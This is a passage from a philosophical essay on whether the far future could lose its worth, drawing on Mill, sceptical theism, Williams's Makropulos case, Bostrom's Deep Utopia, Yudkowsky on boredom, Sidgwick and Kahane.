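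John Stuart Mill proposed that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have known both. Bostrom makes what he calls a Millian best-judge argument for longer lives. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In the same way, ninety-year-olds are better placed than twenty-year-olds to judge whether another year at ninety is worth having. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% were unwilling to give up any of their remaining life in exchange for excellent health. The people who answered on the patients' behalf had expected them to give up considerably more time.

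He makes a similar argument about mental abilities. From what he has seen, musically gifted people are at least as eager to develop their musical ability as people with no ear for music. If greater ability remains rewarding up to the highest level humans now reach, it would be odd if that stopped just beyond it.

This gives us some reason to think that people underrate lives they have not led, and that greater abilities would go on being worth having. However, Bostrom himself notes that very old people may cling to life out of an irrational fear of death. He adds that talented musicians may have become talented because they were unusually keen to begin with, in which case their eagerness does not come from knowing more about what musical ability is like.

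A bigger problem is that a change can also alter the person judging it. Peer, the table-leg carver in *Permutation City*, has also composed operas, so he knows both occupations. But he prefers carving because a program changed his vocation, so we learn nothing from his preference about whether carving is better than composing. Agar makes much the same point about enhancement, where someone could make a choice that is wrong by their old values, acquire new values and then be glad of it. Mill's test therefore needs judges who prefer one life because they have come to know both, not because their preferences have been tampered with.

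The descendant future could contain such judges if the people who change remember their earlier lives and accept each step for good reasons. No human ever became an inhabitant of the unrelated future, so it could not contain them.

Perhaps we cannot properly evaluate posthuman lives before we create them or rule them out, even though we seem to have a duty to do so. Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* that we cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world. In his later article he goes further, claiming that posthuman prospects can be "evaluated only by bringing them about". On this view, we could carry out the duty only by creating the beings we were trying to assess, and their arrival would change who gets to decide.

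A duty to evaluate something does not normally include a duty to produce it, especially when it might turn out to be terrible. Partial knowledge can also be useful. Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock. At each pause, people who had known both the old condition and the new one could tell us about goods just beyond our present understanding, but not about lives that no such series of steps would reach.

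### Hidden goods and the problem of evil

Philosophers of religion have long disagreed about unknown goods. Atheists argue that since we can find no reason that would justify God in permitting certain cases of terrible suffering, there probably is none. This is called a "noseeum" inference (we don't see 'em, so they aren't there). Sceptical theists reply that our failure to find a reason is poor evidence that none exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the modern version of this reply to a 1984 paper by Stephen Wykstra.

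Michael Bergmann, one of the main defenders of sceptical theism, holds that we have no reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. In *Sceptical theism*, McBrayer (2015) mentions another defence, which compares God and humans to a parent and child. A toddler cannot understand why a loving parent would let a stranger stick a needle in her arm, and we may be just as unable to understand God's reasons.

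Bergmann's claim would suit the second speaker well. But if God exists, as the theist believes, then someone knows about the hidden goods and acts with them in view, as the parent does at the doctor's. We have no comparable reason to think that anyone is steering the far future towards goods we cannot see, and it might contain hidden evils instead.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Wykstra later came to regard his original claim, that evil provides no evidence for atheism, as "reckless". He now accepts that the evidence from evil, considered apart from any evidence for God, significantly favors atheism, though not enough to justify believing it. The second speaker could make a similar concession. If we find nothing we care about in a future, that is some evidence, though not proof, that it contains little of value.

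Critics also worry that scepticism about unknown goods will spread to other moral judgements. *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* argues that Bergmann's scepticism is either too mild to block the atheist's inference or so strong that it also blocks similar inferences we rely on in ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose a passer-by sees a child drowning in a pond and can think of no reason to let the child drown. If she cannot conclude that there probably is no such reason, it is hard to see why she should rescue the child. Tomaszewski (2017), in *A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists*, describes the feared result as moral paralysis, in which we cannot decide what to do even in everyday situations.

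The second speaker faces the same problem. If unknown goods make it impossible to judge the far future, they also seem to make it impossible to judge whether we should stop an epidemic, since stopping it affects who will be alive in a thousand years and what they will do. The second speaker can answer that most of what we foresee from stopping an epidemic is familiar, such as people not dying, whereas the descendant and unrelated futures consist largely of unfamiliar things. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and we would still need to know how much unfamiliarity should make us stop trusting our judgment.

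Sceptical theists have replies to the charge of paralysis, but they do not help much here. *Reasonable Action, Dominance Reasoning, and Skeptical Theism* responds to the objection that it is not reasonable for sceptical theists to prevent evil even when they easily could. The objection uses dominance reasoning, which favours an option that does at least as well as its rival in every case and better in some. Perrine argues that the objection leaves out the difference between what is necessary for a good to exist and what is necessary for God to permit it. The second speaker cannot use this reply, because nobody in our dispute is relying on God's permission.

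Tomaszewski draws on Peter Geach's argument that "good" is attributive, meaning it works like "big". A big flea is big for a flea, and a good knife is good as a knife. If this is right, perhaps we can know what makes a human choice a good one without knowing the reasons of God or a galaxy-being, and everyday morality would survive the objection. But the argument doesn't help with "a good future", because a future, unlike a knife, isn't for anything in particular.

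### Comparing a known future with an unknown one

We can avoid paralysis more simply by counting the unknown evils as well as the unknown goods. In a made-up example, future A has a known value of 10. It may also contain an unknown good worth 100, with probability *p*, or an unknown evil worth −100, with probability *q*, but not both. Future B has a known value of 30 and no unknown goods or evils.

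The expected value of A is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

10 + 100*p* − 100*q*

A is better in expectation if this comes to more than 30, which happens only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.2.

| Chance of unknown good (*p*) | Chance of unknown evil (*q*) | Expected value of A | Better in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | B |
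| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | A |

The expected value of A is 10 whether *p* and *q* are both zero or both 0.5. In the first case we know exactly what A is worth, while in the second A is certain to contain something enormously important and we have no idea whether it is good or bad. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to prefer A; we would need some reason to think that the unknown part is more likely to be good than bad.

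The second speaker can be right that a human verdict may be badly wrong, but the same example shows that this needn't give us any reason to change the verdict. With *p* and *q* at 0.5, A has an even chance of being worth 110, so anyone who judges B to be better has an even chance of being badly wrong. Yet that is still the most reasonable verdict if we go by expected value.

If the unknown good and evil were ten times as large, *p* would have to exceed *q* by only 0.02. If they were worth plus and minus a million, a difference of 0.00002 would be enough. So if Sandberg is right that a new kind of value could outweigh all the others put together, the comparison may depend on differences in probability that nobody can estimate. Some people would conclude that we cannot rank A and B. That would undermine the first speaker's claim to know that the future will lose its worth. But it would not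 give us a reason to prefer A, since an equally tiny difference in the other direction would make A much worse than B.

We may sometimes have a reason to set *p* above *q*. If the inhabitants of a future accept each change for good reasons and can turn back from what harms them, they are probably more likely to end up with unknown goods than with unknown evils. Bostrom's evidence that people tend to value the abilities they have gained also supports this. But these reasons apply only to goods that we would come to value if our minds grew. We have no such evidence about unendorsable goods, so they give us no reason to prefer A, however large we imagine them to be.

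## The reply that human experience may become uninteresting

The first speaker can accept that great goods may lie beyond human understanding. They can reply that they claimed only that the future stops being worthwhile from our perspective once human experience has become uninteresting.

This reply is a bigger concession than it seems. It replaces the claim that the future will lose its worth with the claim that the future will hold nothing more of interest to humans. Someone who makes only the second claim has no reason to object to a galaxy of flourishing strangers, and no grounds for saying that it wouldn't matter if they all died.

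To get back to the original claim, the first speaker needs a second premise:

1. At some point, the future will hold nothing more of interest to humans.
2. A future is worthwhile only while it holds something more of interest to humans.
3. Therefore, at some point, the future will stop being worthwhile.

The reply doesn't support premise 2, which seems false of ordinary things. A nurse in the fortieth year of a vaccination campaign gives the same injection all day. Nobody finds the injections interesting, but they are worth giving because they keep children healthy. The first speaker could answer that healthy children matter because they will lead interesting lives, but that would be a strong claim about why health matters, and it would surprise most parents.

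Premise 1 is also more demanding than it looks. People can be interested in things they don't do themselves, as those who study ants for a living are. If intelligent octopuses kept inventing new kinds of music, humans would have something new to follow even after their own composers ran out of ideas. So premise 1 requires that everyone else also runs out of new ideas, or that we can no longer follow them.

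### The Makropulos case

The best-known argument that interest must run out concerns one person. Bernard Williams made it in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams relies on what he calls categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish her novel has a reason to be alive next year, whereas she wants a comfortable bed only if she will be alive to sleep in it. According to an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the core of the argument is that a life is worth living only if we have categorical desires, and that an immortal would exhaust them and become apathetic, so an immortal life would not be worth living.

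Williams argues that acquiring new desires would not help Elina. If her character stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could happen to a person like her, and mean something to her, will already have happened. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, her aims will be so remote from her present ones that she now has no reason to look forward to that life as her own.

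John Martin Fischer replied to the first half of the dilemma in 1994. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy blog, explains that he distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can is self-exhausting, because once you have proved it you have no reason to prove it again. Good meals, music and sex are repeatable. Williams seems to assume that every pleasure would exhaust itself in an endless life. Fischer sees no good reason to believe this, as long as people space their pleasures out, since the same dinner every night would soon become dull. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* similarly argues that eating strawberries every six months may never be as good as the first time, but needn't keep getting worse.

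Other critics doubt that we would exhaust our categorical desires. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the examples of a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works and the desire to cultivate love and friendship. The scientist example assumes there will always be more to discover, which is part of what the first speaker denies. Love is a better example, because we don't love people for the new information they provide. In later work with Ben Mitchell-Yellin, Fischer also separates desires about oneself from desires about others. For example, someone who has eaten ten thousand chocolate chip cookies may still very much want to see her daughter enjoy her first one.

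In reply to the second half of the dilemma, 1000-Word Philosophy points out that toddlers have good reason to live into adulthood, even though their adult selves will want things that no toddler would think of wanting. Toddlers have this reason without being able to see it. Anyone who accepts the example should also accept that we could have reasons to live on as beings whose pursuits we cannot now appreciate. This conclusion is much closer to the second speaker's position than to the first's.

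Williams's defenders now mostly defend weaker claims. Gorman argues that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams while allowing that we might never run out of things to live for. Williams feared reaching a state of indifference so bad that it would have been better to die first, and that remains a danger even if it isn't certain. *Immortality and Meaning*, a 2009 article in the journal *Philosophy*, concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. This seems right about the prediction, since nobody has lived for centuries. Fischer's distinction doesn't depend on the prediction, though. It requires only that some pleasures survive repetition, and there is some evidence for this in ordinary pleasures, such as breakfast,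 that people enjoy for decades.

The article published by IEET also reports an objection from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who says that Williams's arguments and examples are not really about immortality and, if persuasive, have a much wider significance. People can lose their categorical desires at forty-two without taking an elixir. If Elina's trouble is the loss of those desires, the length of her life is only one possible cause, and neither the cause nor the cure need have anything to do with how much humanity has left to discover.

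### One reader and the whole library

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin criticize pessimists about immortality for imagining a person's projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish reading. Even if we accept this picture, a great deal depends on who is reading.

Suppose there are 10,000 great works of art, nobody will ever make another, and each takes a month to appreciate properly. Appreciating them all would take about 833 years. Someone who lives to eighty could get through at most 960. Someone who lives for a thousand years could finish them all with about 167 years left. But if she forgets each work within 800 years, she will have forgotten the first by the time she finishes the last, so she can start again and never run out.

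A work can still be new to a person after it has stopped being new to humanity. If a million people shared out the 10,000 works, each taking one, they could appreciate them all within a month. No work would then be new to humanity, but each person would still have 9,999 left to appreciate. All 10,000 would be new to children born a million years later, just as Mozart's music is new to children today after more than two centuries of listeners.

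Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of that name, says Bostrom spends many pages on whether long lives and astronomical populations would use up our chances to be interesting. Longer lives bring individuals closer to the end of the library, while larger populations leave fewer works for anyone to be the first to find or make. If lives stay short, the first speaker's fear can come true only in the second way, with people losing the chance to discover something nobody had known before. That is a loss, particularly for scientists and artists, but most people never make such a discovery, and we don't usually conclude that their lives contain nothing interesting.

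### Where interest might peak

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", where superintelligent machines have made human labour unnecessary and people can alter human nature as they like. People there could easily edit out the feeling of boredom. Bostrom therefore separates subjective interestingness, whether something holds a person's interest, from objective interestingness, whether it merits interest. A person can find something trivial fascinating, or find a discovery that changes the world boring.

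He forecasts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay at unprecedented levels for a decade or so, then gradually decline to far below the level of even fairly stagnant periods of history. Each discovery can be made only once, and by then the most important ones may already have been made.

The forecast is about history as a whole, and interest can rise and fall very differently over one person's life. Bostrom jokes, in a passage quoted in the *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, that his lectures are unlikely to interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If interest depends on novelty, the most interesting part of a life may be its first few years, and every child born after the historical peak would still have those years.

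The forecast also depends on which discoveries we count. Fundamental truths about nature may be limited in number, but Bostrom notes that people who find meaning in describing the world's changing patterns, through science or art, are less likely to ever run out of material. A historian in the year one million would have nearly a million more years to write about than one working now. Bostrom worries that other minds would do the historian's job far better, which might make her feel useless without making her subject dull.

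Bostrom uses a cup of tea as an example of a pleasure that doesn't depend on discovery. A person may get everything they can out of Shakespeare in a few decades of study, but their 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than the count of table legs in Peer's warehouse. Peer's carving horrified Yudkowsky, but hardly anyone pities a person for drinking a lot of tea. One reason may be that we expect the tea drinker to do other things as well, while Peer only carves.

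### Could minds keep growing?

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* discusses whether we must run out of new things to learn. He starts with a reason to think so. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time teaches you several deep ideas, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place. A second cube is less fun, and a larger one adds little. On this argument, the more you learn, the less you have left to learn, and clever people run out faster.

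But a chimpanzee can't get anything out of a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky argues that as minds grow, problems that were impossible become merely difficult, and this happens faster than old problems become too easy. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size. He thinks that even if the number it would enjoy grows only with the square of its size, there would be far more than anyone could get through before wanting a larger mind.

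He looks for support in mathematics. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules. Among machines with a given number of internal states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, one runs the longest. The longest runs last 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps for machines with one, two, three and four states, and 47,176,870 steps for machines with five. No program can compute the whole series, so it seems that no single insight would cover every case, and the longest-running machines might keep behaving in ways that nobody could have learned from the earlier ones.

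Yudkowsky calls this suggestive, but concedes that a life spent on slightly larger Turing machines might not stay exciting forever. One commenter says that after visiting a few churches, he understood what a church is, and each new one became another variation. The search for the next record-holder could become repetitive in the same way. The mathematics supports the claim that there will always be truths nobody could have predicted, but they may not be worth knowing. Many unpredictable truths aren't, such as the exact arrangement of leaves on a lawn.

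The argument also depends on minds getting bigger. It gives hope to inhabitants of the descendant future, but people who choose to keep human-sized minds may still run out of interesting experiences. The first speaker could take this as support, since their claim was about humans. But the claim would then count against staying human, and give us no reason to think the future as a whole will lose its worth.

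In a sequel, Yudkowsky works out how long someone could live if each year had to be better than the last. Suppose the quality of a life grows with the cube of the size of the mind living it, and has to improve by 2% a year. The mind must then grow by about 0.66% a year, because 1.0066 cubed is roughly 1.02. At that rate it becomes ten times larger every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, enough for eighty tenfold increases, so the lifespan is 80 × 350, or 28,000 years.

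That figure is an overestimate, because it starts with a mind the size of a single atom. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves room for 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. Someone who asked for an improvement of only 0.1% a year could continue for about 370,000 years, still well short of a million.

Storing pleasure as a number in a digital brain would not obviously help. If the number grew by 10% a year, it would become too large for a standard 64-bit format in less than 7,500 years. A bigger format would postpone the problem. But Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what makes any arrangement of bits an experience, so writing down a larger number might not make anyone happier.

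The problem comes from growth at a steady percentage. Yudkowsky notes that a mind that could get by on growing by a fixed amount each year might last until the end of the universe, at least in many versions of cosmology. His main reason for thinking each year should be better than the last is that people get used to good things. In the early studies he mentions, lottery winners were not much happier than average a few years later. But this is a fact about how our brains work, and he is quite willing to change part of it. Fischer's pleasures avoid the problem, because a dinner can be good without being 2% better than last year's.

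The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The End of Possibility*, published on Overcoming Bias, that whole civilisations face a similar limit. Life on a farm once offered few neighbours, few careers and predictable days. Cities, travel and technology have since given people so many options that we expect new ones forever. Hanson thinks this expectation is mistaken, because a finite universe cannot sustain our present rates of growth for even a million years. He expects the possibilities to be known, fixed and, for each person, rather limited for trillions of years after that.

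The point about growth is hard to dispute, but the limits on each person depend partly on Hanson's further guess that our descendants will be much poorer than we are. If he is right about both, people in the far future would live somewhat like the farmers he describes, who had few options and knew most of them in advance. If that is enough to make a future not worth having, it should also count against most of the farming past. Yet few people believe that medieval villagers, whatever else was wrong with their lives, would have been better off unborn because their harvests were much alike.

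### What counts as the same thing again

Whether a future is repetitive depends on how closely we look. Bostrom compares a life with no room for further growth to a kaleidoscope, which endlessly produces new patterns even though its rules and limits stay the same.

*In Praise of Boredom* has a darker version of the same thought. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each has different positions and different opponents. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code running, and it sees itself call the same position evaluator and sort the possible moves the same way in every game. It can no longer find anything new in chess, even though the games haven't changed.

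His solution is to look for novelty at a middle level. Nobody should get bored with breathing, which we can't avoid repeating, or with very general things such as thinking or caring about other people, which leave room for endless variety. We should want new things in between, and he counts something as new if it has a lesson we haven't already learned.

This account of what we find boring fits many cases. Some commenters replied that we put up with repetition whenever it helps us towards a goal, which explains both breathing and pressing the jump button in a video game. But the two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the repetitive future. Its inhabitants still have new conversations and fall in love with people they have never met. Their lives are repetitive if the lesson has to be one that no human has ever learned, but full of novelty if it only has to be new to them.

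Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who judge sameness differently from us. Some find a game new whenever its colours change slightly, so most of their civilisation looks to us like one activity repeated. Others are stricter than us about what counts as new, and might look at a single day of one human's life and never bother with the rest of us. We would hardly accept this as a reason to think that the other eight billion lives add nothing, yet the first speaker treats later centuries of human life in much the same way.

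### People whom nothing bores

If boredom were the only problem, a future civilisation could fix it by altering people. The *Book Review* suggests that in Bostrom's utopia, people could have their brains adjusted so that a walk in the woods filled them with the excitement of a great scientific discovery. Some would object that this is cheating, because the walkers would be excited without having discovered anything.

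This leaves the first speaker with an awkward choice about what "uninteresting" means. Suppose it means that people no longer *feel* interested. Then a small change to the brain would make the future worthwhile again. A disease that made everybody listless would make it worthless too, however much remained to be discovered. Most people who fear the repetitive future would accept neither conclusion, and they would think that an altered population had merely stopped noticing the problem. (Theories that base value on what people would value have to decide whether tastes produced in this way count.)

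Suppose instead that it means nothing is left that *merits* interest. This gives the first speaker the result they want, that altering people's feelings doesn't help. But it also makes it harder to see why the test should mention humans. If a mathematical proof merits interest because it is deep and surprising, it merits the interest of anyone able to follow it. If octopuses discovered such proofs after humans had died out, the future would still contain things that merit interest, and it was supposed to be worthless because it lacked them. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises Bostrom for never exploring how non-humans could fare in his utopia. The first speaker also leaves them out, which is harder to excuse because the speaker's conclusion is about the future as a whole.

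Bostrom also considers a milder change, in which people could shift their criteria of interest slightly each time they ran out of art and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. Wine tasters already do something like this, and we usually say that they have learned to notice what was already there. Yudkowsky's aliens with their recoloured video games seem to have gone wrong by doing the same thing. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to say which differences are worth noticing, and we can't determine that from how much new art someone finds interesting.

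### Would other minds get bored?

Yudkowsky thinks our dislike of repetition is a peculiarity of how humans evolved. Any agent has to divide its time between exploring for better options and exploiting the best one it has found. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for novelty because exploring helped them, and we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using contraception. An efficient agent with simpler goals could explore for a while and then stop.

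Suppose a machine can make 1,000 paperclips a day and has 1,000 days left. It can spend one day searching for a better method instead, with a 10% chance of finding one that makes an extra 100 a day. On average, the search gains 0.1 × 100 × 999, or 9,990 paperclips, and loses 1,000, so it is well worth doing. Once the machine has found the easy improvements, the chance of success might be one in a thousand. With the same number of days left, a search would gain about 100 paperclips on average and still lose 1,000. The machine should then use the best known method every day until the end, and its goals give it no reason to mind the repetition.

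One persistent commenter disagreed, arguing that boredom is useful to almost any agent because an agent that keeps doing the same thing won't find out what else is available. He thought that Yudkowsky's paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has exhausted its options, and that an efficient agent in a largely unexplored world would behave as if it were bored. If he is right, we don't need to worry that nonhuman minds will lack boredom.

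Psychology gives him some support. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps us balance exploring and exploiting. Experiments have linked people's ratings of boredom to how informative a task is and to what else they think they could be doing. But the paper also suggests that seeking information may have acquired a value independent of any immediate reward, which is what Yudkowsky says happened to us.

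Both sides can be partly right. Almost any agent has a reason to explore while there is something useful to find, but only some agents still want novelty afterwards. In the repetitive future, the useful searching is over, so an agent that valued exploration only as a means would not object to it. The first speaker therefore has to rely on the kind of boredom that other minds may well lack, and on this point, at least, the phrase "from our perspective" is accurate.

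Humans may not even share this perspective. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he was describing the human idea of boredom or only his own, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and seem to want a new car mainly for the status. Others replied that those people's lives vary more than they appear to from a distance, and that the people themselves would find it unbearable to repeat one level of a video game forever. That seems likely, but the inhabitants of the repetitive future have lives about as varied as those of the people Hanson had in mind.

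### Is interest a fair test of worth?

A future can be interesting without being good. Bostrom points out that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people who live through them, while an uneventful and orderly future can be good to live in. A century of plagues and revolutions would interest historians, but few people would want their grandchildren to live through it.

It also seems that a life can go well with very little novelty. The *Book Review* describes a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the morning paper, drinks tea, walks the dog and ends the day by the fire with a Jane Austen novel. He is probably happy, and nobody thinks his happiness is illegitimate.

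The first speaker can accept these examples and still hold that interest matters. Given two equally happy futures, many of us would prefer the one in which people were still finding things out. But if novelty is one good among several, losing it makes the future worse but not worthless. If a century of human life is worth 100, and 30 of that comes from novelty, then a century without novelty is still worth 70.

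The future would lose *all* its worth only if novelty worked more like a multiplier, so that the value of everything else fell to zero when novelty did. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, as a quality whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. Consciousness plausibly does work like a multiplier, because there is no love or pleasure to count if nobody experiences anything. Removing novelty leaves both in place, as the tea drinker shows, so we need a further reason to think they would stop mattering.

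In *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) finds a similar gap on the optimistic side. Bostrom suggests that lives of intense beauty and pleasure might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't defend an account of how to weigh one kind of value against another. Without one, we can't tell whether they would. The first speaker also needs such an account, one that gives novelty a very unusual weight.

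One could argue that a repeated experience adds nothing because the world already contains one like it. A reader of *Complex Novelty* attributes a strict version of this view to Peer, for whom an experience has no value if somebody has had exactly the same one before. The reader disagrees because a pleasure or a pain is still real the second time. People have always had toothaches, and there is surely nothing left to learn from another one, but it would still hurt, and a future full of toothache would be worse for it. Anyone who thinks repeated experiences add nothing has to explain why repetition would cancel the value of happiness when it doesn't cancel the badness of pain.

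## Whether there is a standpoint above the human one

The second speaker seems to appeal to a higher standpoint from which human concerns look small. The first speaker can also defend the phrase "from our perspective" by denying that any such standpoint exists. If every judgment of worth has to come from someone, and we are the only ones making any, then adding "from our perspective" does not weaken the claim. Whether this defence works depends on what a higher standpoint is supposed to be. Some philosophers mean a way of counting everyone's good equally, while others mean a point of view belonging to the universe itself, from which our worth would be judged.

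### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had the first of these in mind. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he begins with a single person. We form the idea of someone's "good on the whole" by comparing the good and bad moments of their life and adding them up. He thinks the date of a moment is no reason to care about it more or less. It makes sense to prefer a pleasure today to one tomorrow if tomorrow's is less certain, but not merely because today's comes first.

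He then applies the same reasoning to people instead of moments. We form the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of all individual humans, or of all beings that can feel. No individual's good is more important than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

Sidgwick was right to qualify "the point of view of the Universe" with "if I may say so", since the universe has no point of view. But his argument doesn't require anyone to occupy that standpoint, just as prudence doesn't require anyone to occupy the point of view of a whole life. A woman deciding whether to have a tooth out has to count both this week's pain and next year's relief, but she doesn't have to feel them at the same time.

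Counting people equally is just as ordinary and doesn't require a standpoint above the human one. Suppose a nurse has one dose of medicine and two patients with equally bad migraines. If the medicine would work equally well on both, Sidgwick's principle gives her no reason to favour either. If it would give one patient ten hours of relief and the other two hours, she has a reason to give it to the first, because Sidgwick makes an exception for cases where more good is likely to come about in one life than in another.

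The principle sets how much weight to give each individual's good, but not what that good consists of. Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick says he can find nothing good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thinks people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty would exist without minds. (Moore quotes this passage in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, and replies to it with his two worlds that nobody could ever see.) Sidgwick even concludes that if humans should pursue anything besides happiness for its own sake, it can only be the excellence of *human* existence. So someone can take up the point of view of the universe and still judge what is good by a largely human standard.

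Sidgwick also admitted that he couldn't argue everyone into taking up the point of view of the universe. Some egoists say only that they ought to pursue their own happiness. Sidgwick conceded that nobody can prove to them that the difference between their happiness and other people's isn't all-important. Other egoists claim that their happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed them to seek it. These egoists have to explain why a stranger's equal happiness isn't just as good.

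The first speaker faces the same choice. A claim that is only about what interests humans doesn't have to be impartial, but anyone who says that the future will have lost its worth has to explain why the good of octopuses or strangers should not matter.

### Williams's argument

According to Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Bernard Williams consistently derided Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" as a philosopher's fiction. But in *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) mainly attacks the older and grander idea that human beings have some definite measure of importance in the scheme of things.

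Williams finds the idea that humans have cosmic importance in people who otherwise agree about very little. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated the dignity and excellence of man. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall was one of God's central concerns. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about our tiny planet in the pitiless expanses of space, but on Williams's reading he was still assigning us a cosmic importance, though a very small one.

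Williams's case against all of them goes roughly like this:

1. Human activities could have or lack importance in the scheme of things only if there were a cosmic point of view from which to assess them.
2. There is no cosmic point of view.
3. So human activities neither have nor lack importance in the scheme of things.
4. We know of no other creatures with a point of view on our activities.
5. So there is "no other point of view except ours" from which our activities can have or lack significance.

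Williams doesn't argue for premise 2 at any length. He treats the cosmic point of view as a leftover from religion, since a God who took a special interest in us would have made us important without qualification. A value realist would be more likely to object to premise 1, by arguing that things can be important without being important from any point of view.

If we accept the premises, someone who feels that human life is absurd because it fails a cosmic test is mistaken, since there is no such test to fail. The premises also imply that people who give extra weight to human beings needn't think that humans are important in the scheme of things. They may mean only that humans are more important *to us*. Whether that preference is a prejudice, as critics of "speciesism" say, is a separate question.

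It doesn't follow that only humans matter. Williams thinks concern for animals is part of a humane outlook, so an octopus's pain can matter a great deal from our point of view. It also doesn't follow that ours is the only point of view that could ever count. Besides the cosmos's point of view and ours, Williams mentions a third possibility, that we might one day meet other creatures whose view of our activities we could respect. Step 4 describes how things stand now, but the second speaker is talking about a future in which that step may no longer be true.

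### Impartial without being cosmic

Williams might still have ruled out impartial standards as well as cosmic importance. If so, he has also ruled out the nurse's way of thinking and any attempt to count the good of strangers in the far future as equal to ours.

Williams tries to extend the attack to utilitarians such as Peter Singer, who use the model of an Ideal Observer, an imaginary judge whose attitudes we are supposed to copy as far as we can. In 1952, Roderick Firth described one version as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". The version Williams discusses is less dispassionate. It takes on all the suffering in the world equally and wants there to be as little as possible. The model is meant to correct our bias towards caring far more about suffering that is close to us.

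Williams objects that the observer's view has no clear connection with what any of us should do. Much of the suffering the observer sees comes from animals hurting other animals, and Williams thinks there is something crazy about the idea that we should police nature. He also argues that if a person really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, it would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who let that experience guide them would annihilate the planet if they could.

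The objection about policing nature concerns what we have reason to do. An impartial observer could be right that a world with less predation would be better, even if we would be mad to try to bring it about.

The objection about the nightmare depends on features of the model that impartiality doesn't require. This observer cares only about suffering. One that also took on all the joy in the world might want the planet to carry on, depending on how much there was of each and how they compared. The urge to annihilate everything comes from counting only suffering, and someone concerned only with their own street could do the same. We can also count people equally without feeling what they feel. A minister deciding where to build a flood barrier can treat every household in two valleys as equally important without sharing their grief.

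So impartial standards are still defensible. Williams is more convincing when he says that we can't step outside human life altogether and then regulate our concerns by "criteria derived from nowhere". Sidgwick would disagree, because he thought any rational being could see that impartiality was correct. But people can be impartial without agreeing with Sidgwick. They learn fairness from dividing cakes and waiting their turn, and they can extend it to beings they will never meet. On this account, impartiality is part of a human standard.

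Williams could accept this and reply that fairness is then just one human concern among many, with no automatic authority over the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he held that what is important depends ultimately on each person having a life to lead, and he thought impersonal moral theories lose sight of this. In his example, a man can rescue only one of two people and chooses his wife. If he first has to check that saving one's wife is morally permissible, he has had one thought too many. That seems right about the rescue, but it is less clear that it applies to comparing futures a million years away, where no such relationship is involved and the question is only which would be better.

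### Kahane on significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) argues that Williams misunderstands people who look at the night sky and feel that nothing we do matters. Williams thinks they are confused about whether value is objective, but Kahane thinks they are worried about significance, which is different from value.

To be significant, in his sense, something must have or bring about enough value to make a real difference and so merit our attention. A stain on your suit is bad, but it would be wrong to dwell on it if you had just witnessed a terrible tragedy. The stain is as bad as it was before, but it is less significant because of what else is now in view. This is why things tend to lose significance as the view widens. An accident that fills many pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England.

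Kahane's cosmic standpoint is the widest view of this kind, in which "literally all things are considered". It is defined by how much we take into account and doesn't depend on where value comes from, so we can use it without believing in objective value.

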